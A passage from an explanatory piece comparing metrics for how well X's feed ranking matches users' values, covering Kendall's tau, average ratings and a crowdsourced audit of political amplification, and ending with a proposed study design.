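The two measures also differ in their best possible score. A feed ordered exactly as a user's sliders specify would have a tau of 1. The best possible correlation between users' values and the values X amplifies is much less clear, because people's slider settings had an average correlation of only 0.39 with their values. A feed that followed the sliders exactly might therefore score closer to 0.4 than to 1, which would make X's −0.150 look somewhat less bad.

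Tau and the average rating also respond to different changes. If ten tweets are in the order a user wants, reversing the list lowers tau from 1 to −1 but leaves the average rating the same, since it doesn't depend on order. Replacing all ten with tweets the user likes less, arranged in the user's preferred order, lowers the average rating but returns tau to 1.

The direction of a result can depend on the measure. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, found that Twitter gave left-leaning users more from accounts that shared their politics. Among 51 far-left participants, it amplified posts by far-left accounts they followed by about 22%, with a plausible range of 5% to 43%. This can be consistent with the later finding that X works against Democrats' values, because an account can share a reader's politics and still post things that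 clash with the reader's values. For example, the audit counts a left-wing account that gloats over an opponent's humiliation as a match for a left-wing reader, even if that reader cares most about kindness and the posts probably clash with their values.

The studies also differ in their participants, posts and dates, and X changed its ranking several times between them. A better comparison would use one group of users and one set of posts. Researchers could ask each person for their values, slider settings and opinion of every post, record what they did with the posts, and see which measures agree. They could also ask the same people a month later whether they are glad to have had the feed, and see which measure best predicts their answers. None of the studies here did that, so we don't know which of these gaps users would most like a platform to close.
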